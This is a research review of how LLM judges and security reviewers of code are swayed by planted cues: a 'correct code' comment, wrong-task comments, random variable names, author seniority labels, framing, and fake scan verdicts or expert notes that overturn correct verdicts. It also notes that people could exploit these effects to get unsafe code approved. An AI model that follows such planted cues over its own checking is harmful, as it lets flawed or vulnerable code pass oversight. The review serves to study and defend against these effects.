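Moon and colleagues print the judge's reasoning for two programs, one of which calculates how many power strips are needed to turn one socket into a given number. The program is wrong because it prints 0 instead of 1 when a single strip provides more sockets than needed. With no comment in the code, the judge wrote that the answer should be 1 and rejected the program. With the comment "correct code" at the top, it wrote the same but accepted the program. With random variable names, it wrote that 0 was the right answer.

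The other program correctly calculates how long a group of people needs to travel through six cities. Its last step subtracts 1 and adds 5. When the researchers added wrong-task comments, the judge marked this formula as wrong and proposed adding 4 instead, which gives the same result. The judge made the same mistake with a beginner comment and with an unused function.

The comments in the second example describe the wrong task and also report errors in the program. One describes the program's treatment of taxis and airplanes as "false", and another includes the claim that the program "incorrectly assumes" something about the ship. A judge that believed these comments would have been responding to reported errors. If o4-mini often wrote comments like these, the wrong-task results overstate the effect of an ordinary outdated comment.

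### How much incorrect code passed with no cue

Even without a cue, GPT-4o accepted about 40% of the incorrect programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash 35% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%. For GPT-4o, that 40% is a larger problem than the extra 11% of incorrect programs it accepted with the "correct code" comment.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found similar results with different code. GPT-4-turbo was the best of their eight judges, yet it accepted half of the incorrect Java and Python functions as correct.

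But some judges make the opposite error, rejecting correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked only for a yes or no. Across three sets of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 2% to 11% of the buggy programs but rejected 26% to 36% of the correct ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted at most 7% of the buggy programs and rejected 26% to 59% of the correct ones.

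The difference may come from the programs or the prompt. Many of the bugs in Jin and Chen's study were deliberate faults in short functions, whereas Moon and colleagues used people's failed contest entries. The prompt does affect the verdicts. When Jin and Chen also asked for an explanation and a corrected program after any "no", GPT-4o rejected 73% of correct programs in one set and 88% in another. The model had to give its verdict first, so the request itself seems to have made it stricter.

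Whether a shift makes a judge more accurate therefore depends on the errors the judge already makes. A cue that makes GPT-4o stricter would correct many of its errors on the contest programs, but would make its main error on Jin and Chen's tasks more common.

### Longer names and more unused code

To study names more closely, Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in the Python programs with random strings of 1 to 48 letters and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Single letters made the judge slightly stricter than it was with the original names, but longer names made it accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. This effect grew with the length of the names.

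They suggest that the judge takes long names as a sign of sophistication. A simpler explanation is that random names make a program harder to follow, so the judge misses faults. GPT-4o's results fit the second explanation better, because random names lowered its accuracy on incorrect programs by 4.5 points but hardly changed it on correct ones.

Other research suggests that models rely on names to understand code. In *CodeCrash* (2025), models predicted what programs would output. Renaming lowered their accuracy by an average of 8.2 points on a set of programs with meaningful function names, but by only 2.4 points on a set without them. Contest programs often already use names like `n` and `i`, so random names could hurt performance more in ordinary software.

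Names can also mislead a model. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) asked models to find programs that implement particular algorithms. With random names, the share of matching programs the models found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a larger share of the programs they picked were right. A function called `sort_items` may not sort anything, and a model that can't see the name has to look at what the code does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) likewise treats names as useful information but says a model's reading of a program shouldn't change when only the names do.

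A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding more made Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly lenient.

| Unused functions | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

With eight functions, the programs were more than five times as long as the originals. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of apparent complexity. A third possibility is that the judge was reacting to a file of mostly good code, since the added functions were all correct solutions to other problems. Padding the programs with poor code of the same length would help test this.

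### Writing test cases before judging

Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash check the Python programs against test cases. The model first read the task and wrote at least three tests, each with an input and an expected output. It then received the program and worked through the tests in writing, without running any code.

| Change | Correct programs: standard prompt | Correct: with test cases | Incorrect programs: standard prompt | Incorrect: with test cases |
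|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| "Correct code" comment | +8.4 | +8.1 | −11.7 | −6.7 |
| Random names | +4.7 | +5.7 | −11.7 | −7.4 |
| Wrong-task comment | −10.8 | −3.3 | +13.0 | +3.4 |
| Unused function | +1.9 | +4.0 | −6.7 | −5.2 |

The test cases helped most against wrong-task comments, perhaps because the model wrote the tests before it saw the program. They remind the judge of the actual task. They helped much less against the "correct code" comment, which still raised accuracy on correct programs by about 8 points.

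Without any cue, the judge accepted far fewer correct programs, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. One likely reason is that the model sometimes wrote the wrong expected output, which would make a correct program appear to fail. It could also make mistakes when working out what the program would do. Running the tests would remove these mistakes, but the expected outputs could still be wrong.

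### Newer judges and judges that can run code

Nobody appears to have retested all six changes with judges from 2026. In *CodeCrash*, comments and names misled larger and newer models less, which suggests the effects may have shrunk. But those models were predicting a program's output, and a judge that looks for reasons to accept or reject a program could respond differently.

The closest follow-up, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), put the cues beside the code. It asked two small Qwen models and a GPT-based judge to choose the better of two pieces of code, and added notes about the candidates, for example that one was a refined version and the other an unrefined draft. The largest shift for the GPT-based judge came from a note that one candidate included "rich formatting and engaging trivia", which lowered its accuracy at choosing between software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.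 The code hadn't changed, so the drop came from the note, even though the judge could have checked its claim about formatting.

A false note can mislead language model judges even when they can run code. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers recorded each judge's majority verdict from three runs, then added a note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. A few of these may have changed without the note, because majority verdicts can still vary between reruns.

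In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but failed the agent because, according to the note, part of the task was unfinished. Three language models classified the harmful changes and attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes to this pattern, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. The power strip example seems to follow much the same pattern.

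The notes overturned fewer verdicts on software repairs with executable tests than on tasks that were harder to check. A note in the middle of the agent's record had about half the effect of the same note in the judge's main instructions. Brown and colleagues didn't test code comments, but a comment is more like a note in the record than one in the instructions, so its effect might also be smaller.

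When a one-line warning told Sonnet 4.6 not to rely on earlier verdicts, false notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. Notes also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. That loss is smaller than it looks, since only about a third of such corrections came from a better investigation.

When good tests exist, a developer can base the final verdict directly on their results, so that no comment or note can override them. The tests need checking too, since Crupi and colleagues found that an empty function passed every test for 9 of the 230 Java problems in a widely used benchmark. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the judge's corrected version. In the travel example, the two versions would have given identical outputs, exposing the judge's mistake.

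### Whether a wrong comment should count against code

Moon and colleagues asked the judges whether each program correctly carried out its task. A wrong comment isn't a defect by that standard, because deleting it leaves every output unchanged. Their prompt also required the code to "align logically with the task description", which a strict reader might take to rule out comments about another task. That reading doesn't explain the travel example, where the judge repeated a claim from the comments and criticised a correct formula, without saying that the comments were inaccurate.

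When a comment leads a model to penalise code, a developer will find it hard to notice, because the model could easily claim a logical error as its reason. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs with no added cues. Nearly half claimed a logical error, often without an example that would show it, while complaints about style or readability were rare.

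In an ordinary code review, a wrong comment is a defect because another developer may rely on it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to check statements about what a function should guarantee when it finishes. They were less accurate when the comment left out part of the guarantee than when it matched exactly, yet more confident with an incomplete comment than with none.

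*Maestro* (2026), a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work, sensibly instructs a judge to put correctness first and efficiency second, while still allowing it to request a revision if comments are misleading. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes a similar separation of major and minor issues, with a category of minor warnings for redundant code and unused variables that don't affect how a program runs.

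A wrong comment can also be fair evidence about correctness. Someone who describes the wrong task may have misunderstood the problem, so the program deserves a more careful check. The words "correct code" are much weaker evidence, because anyone can write them and people who submit faulty code usually believe it works. A judge that accepts more programs because of "correct code" is therefore harder to defend than one that is stricter after a wrong comment. As with author labels, either comment should matter very little once the judge has checked the program.

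A developer who wants a verdict on correctness can automatically remove comments before the judge sees the code, then ask separately whether the comments are accurate. Removing them may not impair the judge much. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), removing comments lowered at least one quality score for every model, but the models still seemed able to assess how easy the code was to read. The main exception is a comment that states an assumption, such as that a list is already sorted. If the task description doesn't include that assumption, the developer should add it before removing the comment.

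Standard tools can also remove many unused functions. Names are harder to deal with, because replacing them all with neutral ones would remove information that helps the judge understand the program.

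## Author, task wording and earlier scans in security code review

Even when a program's comments are removed, a security review prompt still has to describe the task, and it may include who wrote the code and what an earlier scan found. Shahriar and colleagues tested the effects of all three cues by asking eight models whether code was vulnerable, meaning it had a flaw an attacker could exploit.

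### Six pairs of cues

The main test used PrimeVul, a set of 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets with a benign counterpart for each. The researchers also used 1,242 Java and 970 Python snippets from the CleanVul set. These were all vulnerable, so they can show changes in recall but not in false positives.

The neutral prompt was an instruction to review the code and decide whether it was safe or vulnerable. The other prompts added a reassuring or alarming cue, paraphrased here.

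| Cue | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Team member | The author is a principal security engineer who used to work in a well-known Google security team | The author is a newly hired junior developer, fresh from university |
| Contributor | The author has contributed for years, and thousands of accepted changes made the software faster | The author is new to the project and has had inefficient code rejected elsewhere |
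| Consequence | Clearing safe code correctly avoids delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a damaging breach |
| Task | Check that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Look for possible violations of those guidelines |
| Scan verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable |
| Security check | The code passed the checks required before merging | The code did not pass those checks |

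Even without a cue, the models were poor at telling vulnerable code from benign code. GPT 5.2 flagged 90.1% of the vulnerable C/C++ snippets but also 86.0% of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73.1% and 63.5%, and Llama 4 flagged 91.3% and 90.8%. A cue can more easily change the verdict when a model can barely distinguish the two, so better detectors might be harder to sway.

### How far each cue moved the verdicts

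The recall gap is the model's recall with the alarming cue minus its recall with the reassuring one. A positive gap means the model caught more vulnerable snippets with the alarming cue. The table gives the gaps on C/C++ code in percentage points.

| Model | Team member | Contributor | Consequence | Task | Scan verdict | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | +12.6 | +20.9 | +36.3 | +15.0 | +9.2 | +9.7 |
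| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +45.9 | +35.0 | +29.7 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +17.5 | +19.8 | +22.0 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +21.6 | +11.2 | +25.5 | +30.4 | +27.7 | +9.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.5 | +29.7 | +26.0 | −9.4 | +21.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +1.1 | +21.5 | +11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +13.6 | +16.9 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | 0.0 | +19.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +7.8 |

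The consequence and task cues moved all eight models in the same direction, in Java and Python as well as C/C++. The average absolute gap on C/C++ was 25.2 points for the consequence cue, 19.6 for the task cue and 19.3 for the scan verdict. The other three cues averaged between 12 and 15 points.

Shahriar and colleagues' main figures are 33.2% for framing (the consequence and task cues), 23.5% for earlier scans and 18.4% for author labels. Each is a gap in recall, expressed as a share of each model's neutral recall and averaged over the three sets of languages. The researchers acknowledge that dividing by neutral recall makes models with low recall look more easily swayed. For example, a gap of 20 points is 61% of DeepSeek's neutral recall on C/C++ but only 22% of Gemini's.

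Of the 48 C/C++ gaps, 43 were statistically significant under McNemar's test. The exceptions were both author cues for Claude, the contributor cue for GPT and Gemini, and the security check for GPT. The researchers also repeated the experiments three times on a smaller set for every model except Gemini, and 37 of the 42 gaps had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to zero reduced the average gap only from 19.7 to 18.5 points.

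### The benefit of clearing safe code

The consequence cue worked mainly by making the models miss flaws that they caught under the neutral prompt.

| Model | Recall: neutral prompt | Benefit of clearing safe code | Cost of missing a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 91.3% | 54.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% | 10.6% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 20.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3% | 16.7% | 42.2% |
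| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 50.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 69.1% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 53.5% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 73.6% | 93.5% |

The sentence about avoiding delays lowered recall by about 25 points on average. The sentence about breaches barely changed the average, although it raised DeepSeek's recall and lowered Claude's and Llama 3.3's. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a model asked to find vulnerabilities already treats a breach as the main danger, while a reminder about delays gives it a new reason to call code safe.

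They describe the two sentences as logically equivalent, like the two accounts of the disease programmes in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But those accounts described the same outcomes, while one of these sentences is about false alarms and the other is about missed flaws. A sensible reviewer should care about the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a snippet has a 30% chance of being vulnerable. If a missed flaw is four times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag anything with a chance above 20% (1 ÷ (1 + 4)), including this snippet. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50% and the reviewer should let the snippet pass. A developer who stresses the harm false alarms do therefore gives the reviewer some reason to flag less.

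The size of the change is harder to justify. Llama 3.3 went from catching about half of the vulnerable snippets to about a tenth, even though the sentence gave no costs and described a benefit that any reviewer could take for granted. A developer could easily add such a sentence to reduce nuisance alerts without expecting the model to miss so many more vulnerabilities.

### Checking compliance or looking for violations

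The task cue mostly had the opposite effect. Compared with the neutral prompt, asking the models to check compliance lowered recall by an average of 3.5 points, while asking them to look for violations raised it by 16.1 points. Claude's recall was 73.1% with the neutral prompt, 75.5% with the compliance wording and 92.4% with the violation wording.

This is weaker evidence of a framing effect, because the two prompts set different tasks. Code can break a guideline without giving an attacker anything to exploit. The output format still required a verdict on whether the code was vulnerable, so a model could report a minor violation only by answering yes. Some of the extra flags may therefore be reasonable answers to the prompt, even though they were counted only as verdicts on vulnerability.

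### What the author labels changed

All five open models caught more flaws when the author seemed less experienced. For Mistral, labelling the author a security engineer lowered recall from 81.6% to 64.1%, and labelling the author a junior developer raised it from 81.6% to 87.6%. The security engineer label accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between the two labels.

The contributor descriptions mention speed and efficiency but not security, yet they produced larger gaps than the team member descriptions in four of the five open models. Llama 3.3 caught 39.4% of the vulnerable snippets when they were attributed to the long-time contributor and 85.3% when the same snippets were attributed to the newcomer. A gap this large is hard to defend, because inefficient code isn't necessarily insecure. However, the descriptions also differ in how well known the author is within the project,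 and a reviewer might have some reason to be more careful with a stranger's code.

GPT 5.2 reacted the other way to the team member labels, flagging more of the vulnerable code when it was attributed to the security engineer. Its recall was 94.0% with that label, 89.6% with the junior developer label and 90.1% with no label. The published figures imply that it flagged about 24 vulnerable snippets only under the security engineer label and 5 only under the junior developer label. The contributor labels changed verdicts in both directions, with 15 snippets flagged only for the newcomer and 11 only for the long-time contributor.

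#### Twelve changes one way and fifteen the other

Claude's recall was 83.2% for the security engineer and 82.5% for the junior developer. The difference is the net effect of the 27 changes described in the first section, 12 towards vulnerable and 15 towards safe. If rerun noise caused all 27, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time, but author effects that push in opposite directions would explain the split equally well.

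Estimates from other studies don't answer the question. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 26 prompts ten times each and reached its most common verdict in 81.9% of runs in one setup and 85.8% in another. Even at the higher rate, two runs under identical conditions on 435 snippets would disagree on at least 60. Claude changed only 27 verdicts here, so it was probably steadier on this task. The code may also have differed between runs in the other study, which would add variation that doesn't come from the judge.

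The repeat runs by Shahriar and colleagues give a better idea of the noise across models. The average standard deviation was 3.33 points on a set with 180 vulnerable snippets. If this refers to the recall gap, random changes on 36 of the snippets would produce it, because the difference between the number of heads and tails in 36 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 6, and 6 is 3.33% of 180. Around 20% of a typical model's verdicts may therefore change between identical runs. These changes mostly cancel out in a recall gap, so they don't cast doubt on the large gaps, but they make counts of individual flips hard to interpret.

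#### An effect that the gap misses

Adding either team member label changed Claude's results more than switching between the two labels did. Its recall was about 10 points higher with either label than when no author was named. Its false positive rate also rose, from 63.5% with no author to 79.5% for the security engineer and 77.9% for the junior developer.

The same thing happened in the other languages. In Java, Claude's recall was 54.2% with no label, 61.0% with the junior developer label and 70.8% with the security engineer label, a gap of nearly 10 points between the two labels. The finding that author labels barely changed Claude's recall on net applies only to the C/C++ snippets.

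The contributor labels left Claude's C/C++ recall at about 73%, so naming an author isn't enough to cause the rise. Both team member labels describe the author as part of "our" team, which might make the prompt resemble a real workplace review, though the study doesn't test this. A label with an ordinary developer's name and no description of their experience would be a useful baseline.

### The same kind of label in front of engineers

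Experienced people also respond to an author's seniority. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four snippets, three of which contained planted bugs. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether a snippet's author was an entry-level or a principal engineer, and whether the author had used AI.

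The engineers rated the code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was junior. The effects were small, with a difference of 0.148 in the combined rating on a standardised scale. The p-value for security was 0.026. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect, perhaps because nearly all the engineers themselves used AI to write code.

The engineers didn't leave more comments on the junior author's code, so there is no sign that they examined it more closely, although the number of comments doesn't show how many of the planted bugs they found. Butler and colleagues call the result a junior penalty, but they didn't test a version without a job title, so the principal title may have raised the ratings rather than the junior title lowering them.

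The effect is in the same direction as in the open models. Comparing effect sizes would be misleading, because the engineers rated security on a five-point scale and the models gave yes/no verdicts.

### What an earlier scan changed

Earlier scan results influenced some models in opposite ways. The table shows recall on C/C++ code when the prompt included an explicit verdict from an automated analysis.

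| Model | Neutral prompt | Scan marked it safe | Scan marked it vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% | 28.3% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 61.2% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 90.3% | 81.1% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 85.0% | 75.6% |

Claude's judgements changed much more with the scan than with the author. GPT 5.2 didn't respond to the safe verdict, but it caught 9 points fewer flaws when the prompt correctly reported a vulnerability. Kapetanovic and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4.1, whose judgements moved towards earlier scores and labels. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model from the same company will respond in the same direction.

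Mistral's judgements also shifted against the explicit verdict, but they shifted in line with the result of the security check. Its recall fell to 72.2% when the code had passed the check and rose to 93.8% when it hadn't. The reversal appeared in all three sets of languages, so it's unlikely to be an accident of one test set. Shahriar and colleagues don't explain these reversals.

Softer wording of the scan result mattered mainly when the result was favourable. In five models that followed the scans, an explicit safe verdict moved recall by an average of 11.1 points from the neutral baseline, compared with 4.1 points for a passed check. A vulnerable verdict and a failed check each moved it by about 8 points.

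A real scan can be good evidence, especially when the judge sees only one function and the scan covered the whole program. The scan results here carried no information, because the researchers attached both verdicts to every snippet. Like Kapetanovic and colleagues' random scores, they looked genuine, so following them wasn't necessarily a reasoning error. But Claude missed more of the vulnerable snippets after a safe verdict, nearly 39% compared with 27% without one.

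### Flaws that need reasoning about the program

Some flaws are visible in a line or two, such as code that copies text into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length. Others depend on what happened earlier in the program. To find a division by zero, for example, a reviewer has to work out whether the divisor can be zero at that line.

Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common flaw types in PrimeVul into eight that need this kind of reasoning and six with recognisable patterns. The table gives the average recall gap for each group, ignoring its direction.

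| Cue | Flaws that need reasoning | Flaws with recognisable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Author, both versions | 17.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Scan verdict | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| Security check | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| Task | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Consequence | 25.7 | 24.8 |

Author labels had the largest effect on division by zero, with an average gap of 24.3 points, and the smallest on double frees (releasing the same piece of memory twice), with a gap of 5.0 points.

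Shahriar and colleagues' explanation is that a recognisable flaw gives the model strong evidence, whereas a flaw that needs reasoning leaves it close to its decision threshold. Such reasoning appears to be hard for models even without a cue. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that they often lose track of the order in which complex code runs, or overlook a step that makes dangerous input safe.

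The consequence cue is an exception because its reminder about delays was strong enough to lower recall for both kinds of flaw, by 30.4 points for those that need reasoning and 27.3 points for those with patterns.

A ceiling effect explains part of the difference for the task cue. In four models, neutral recall averaged 90.8% for flaws with patterns and 79.2% for the others, so the instruction to look for violations had less room to improve recall for flaws with patterns.

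The division between the groups is also debatable. Two of the researchers classified the flaws independently and agreed on 13 of the 14 types. They disagreed on race conditions, where the result depends on the timing of separate operations, and eventually put them in the pattern group. Double frees arguably belong in the reasoning group too, since finding one requires tracking what memory the program has already released. Moving both types would narrow the gap for author labels from 8.4 points (17.0 against 8.6) to 4.6 points (14.7 against 10.1).

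Some types also have few examples, because any type with more than eight snippets was included. Random changes can create large gaps in groups that small, and averaging the gaps' absolute values keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Noise may be greater for flaws near the model's threshold, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

### Correct verdicts based on flaws that don't exist

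A model can correctly label code as vulnerable and still miss the flaw. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine snippets that GPT 5.2 called safe both with no author named and with a junior developer named as the author, but vulnerable with a security engineer named instead. All nine counted as improvements in the test, but GPT 5.2 had identified the real flaw in only two. It was partly right about two others and wrong about five.

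One snippet assumes, without checking, that every attribute in a file has a different name, so a file with duplicate names crashes the program. With the security engineer label, GPT said the code stored pointers to a loop variable, which could later point to invalid memory. The code had no such problem. Under the neutral prompt, GPT had called the code safe because its pointers referred to stable elements.

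Nine snippets from one model are too few to estimate how common this is. They were also unusually hard, because GPT had already missed the flaw under two other prompts. The count needs a baseline as well, since models give wrong reasons for correct verdicts even without a cue.

As a rough comparison, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten models 114 vulnerable pieces of code and their repaired versions, and compared each explanation with a root cause that human experts had checked. The reasoning was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one as good practice, so a developer who followed its advice would leave the flaw in place.

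If GPT's explanations were wrong 30.3% of the time regardless of the cue, five or more out of nine would be wrong about 10% of the time. The nine snippets therefore don't show that the author label made GPT's explanations worse, though they do show that some of the apparent gain in recall didn't come from finding more flaws.

Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the explanations with the root causes. When humans checked 400 cases, GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of those it had marked as mismatches and 1.5% of those it had marked as matches. The 30.3% figure is therefore approximate, but GPT-5's errors are too rare to account for most of it.

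#### When the rest of the program is missing

A reported flaw can also seem invented because the model saw only part of the program. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes a repaired function that calls another function to resize a block of memory. GPT-4o couldn't see the second function and assumed that it might fail and return nothing, which would make the next line unsafe. The model's reasoning was sound, but it judged the repaired function vulnerable when the correct label was safe.

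*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) gives a similar example from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A model reported that copying a piece of text could overflow the memory set aside for it. Whether the report is correct depends on assumptions about code outside the fragment under review.

Shahriar and colleagues also used single functions, so some of the false positives may be reasonable concerns about code outside the function. But that doesn't explain why GPT described the same pointers in incompatible ways.

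#### Flaws that disappear on the next run

Flags that don't match a known flaw are often less stable too. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells security scanners, had models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the findings that matched the company's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of those that didn't match. Nearly half of the unmatched findings appeared only once. Some unmatched findings could be real flaws that the scanner missed, but a developer would struggle to act on a list that changes so much.

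*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that no model gave fully consistent results across three runs. Repeating a scan can therefore help a developer decide which findings to investigate first, but it can't remove the effect of a cue that appears in every run.

### What ten words can't show

The output format limits what the experiment can show about why the models reached their verdicts. The models had to give a yes/no verdict first, then a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words. The prompt also told them not to write out their reasoning.

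In ten words, a model can name a type of flaw but can rarely explain how it arises. A correct explanation of the duplicate names would cover the missing check, the assumption that fails and the resulting crash. A model that identified all three might mention only the crash and be marked partly correct. The limit can also hide mistakes, since a phrase such as "missing input check" could fit many snippets and doesn't show whether the model found the right check.

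The models gave their verdicts before explaining them, so these results may also overstate how much a cue would sway a model that works through the code before deciding. Some models may have reasoned internally first, but the short explanation wouldn't show it.

The line numbers offer a better test than the explanations alone, because the researchers could compare every reported line with the location of the known flaw instead of checking only nine snippets. This would show how many of the extra flags pointed to the right place, though the model could still flag the right line for the wrong reason. Longer explanations for a sample of those flags could then separate real detections from lucky ones.

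### Information that the security verdict doesn't need

A developer can easily leave the author's name and experience out of the prompt. The description of a change is harder to remove, because it may explain what the code is supposed to do or state an assumption the code doesn't show. Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding the description when the model judges security and using it only to check whether the code does what its author intended. They haven't tested this, and hiding the description could still remove information the security review needs.

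Withholding these details also matters because people could deliberately exploit the effects to get unsafe code approved.

Every prompt needs some task wording, and the developer can choose it by testing several versions on both vulnerable and benign code from the same project. Testing on vulnerable code alone would favour the instruction to look for violations, which raised every model's recall but also made most models flag far more benign code.

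## Whether cues change how carefully a model checks

Testing a prompt on both vulnerable and benign code shows which errors a cue causes, but not why. Suppose a judge passes more code when the prompt names a senior engineer as the author. It may have checked less carefully and missed more flaws. It may have checked just as carefully but applied a lower threshold of evidence for passing the code. Or it may have reasonably inferred that senior engineers write code with fewer flaws.

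A model that uses the label sensibly also moves its threshold. Error rates can therefore help distinguish less checking from the other two explanations, but telling those two apart requires a standard for how far the threshold should have moved.

### Putting numbers on discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory treats a judge as weighing up some amount of evidence for each item and accepting the item if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of correct programs that the judge accepts and F the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for discrimination, d', and threshold, c:

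d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge that accepts 84% of correct programs and 16% of incorrect ones has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. One that accepts both kinds equally often has a d' of 0, however strict it is. A positive c means the judge tends to reject programs, and a negative c means it tends to accept them.

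Moon and colleagues don't report d' or c for their experiments with code comments, so the values below were calculated for this report from their published accuracies on C++ programs.

| Change to the code | GPT-4o: d' | GPT-4o: c | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: d' | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: c | Gemini 2.0 Flash: d' | Gemini 2.0 Flash: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | −0.52 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 1.24 | −0.15 |
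| "Correct code" comment | 1.60 | −0.83 | 1.25 | −0.28 | 1.37 | −0.43 |
| Wrong-task comment | 1.10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.23 | 0.18 |
| Random names | 1.30 | −0.58 | 0.94 | −0.04 | 1.25 | −0.30 |

The "correct code" comment made all three judges more lenient without lowering their discrimination. With 200 programs of each kind, each d' is uncertain by about ±0.3, so the small rises could be noise.

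The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among correct programs as among incorrect ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends checking this assumption, because if it is false, d' can change even when only the threshold has moved. Suppose the evidence is 1.5 units higher on average for correct programs but varies 30% more among incorrect ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 then raises the calculated d' from 1.38 to 1.50, about as much as the comment raised GPT-4o's d'.

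#### Whether "correct code" makes a judge skip the check

Moon and colleagues suggest that a claim of correctness may lead a judge to skip detailed analysis or do it superficially. The simplest version of this idea doesn't fit their results. If the comment made Claude accept a random share of the programs it would otherwise have rejected, that share would have to be 48% to raise its acceptance of correct programs from 65.2% to 81.8%. Claude would then have accepted about 59% of the incorrect programs, rather than the 36.5% it actually accepted, and its d' would have dropped to 0.69.

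A shift in Claude's threshold is enough to explain the figures, without assuming that it checked less carefully. Claude could still have skimmed selectively, for instance by stopping sooner on programs that already looked fine.

#### Lower discrimination without less effort

The wrong-task comment made the judges stricter and lowered GPT-4o's d' by 0.36 in C++. On its own, that fall could be partly chance, but GPT-4o's d' also fell by 0.16 to 0.41 in Python, Java and JavaScript. Claude's d' fell in all four languages. Gemini's fell clearly in Java and JavaScript but hardly changed in C++ and Python.

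A judge's discrimination can fall even when it checks just as carefully. It may carefully compare the program with the wrong task, or accept a comment's false claim about an error. Random names may make the program harder to follow.

A model can also have the relevant information and fail to use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked small open models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. For short chat messages, the probes had a median d' of 1.35, while many of the models' own answers had a d' below zero. The activations contained enough information to separate the two kinds of text, but the answers often pointed the wrong way. Laubrock compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and did not test cues, but the same method could show whether a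 misleading comment stops a model from detecting a bug or only stops the bug from affecting its verdict.

### The volume knob in security review

Shahriar and colleagues argue that author labels, task wording and earlier scans make a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable without improving its ability to find flaws. They compared the change in recall with the change in the false positive rate for 48 combinations of model and cue. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.994 (95% interval 0.916 to 1.073), so a cue that raised recall by 10 points typically raised the false positive rate by about 10 points.

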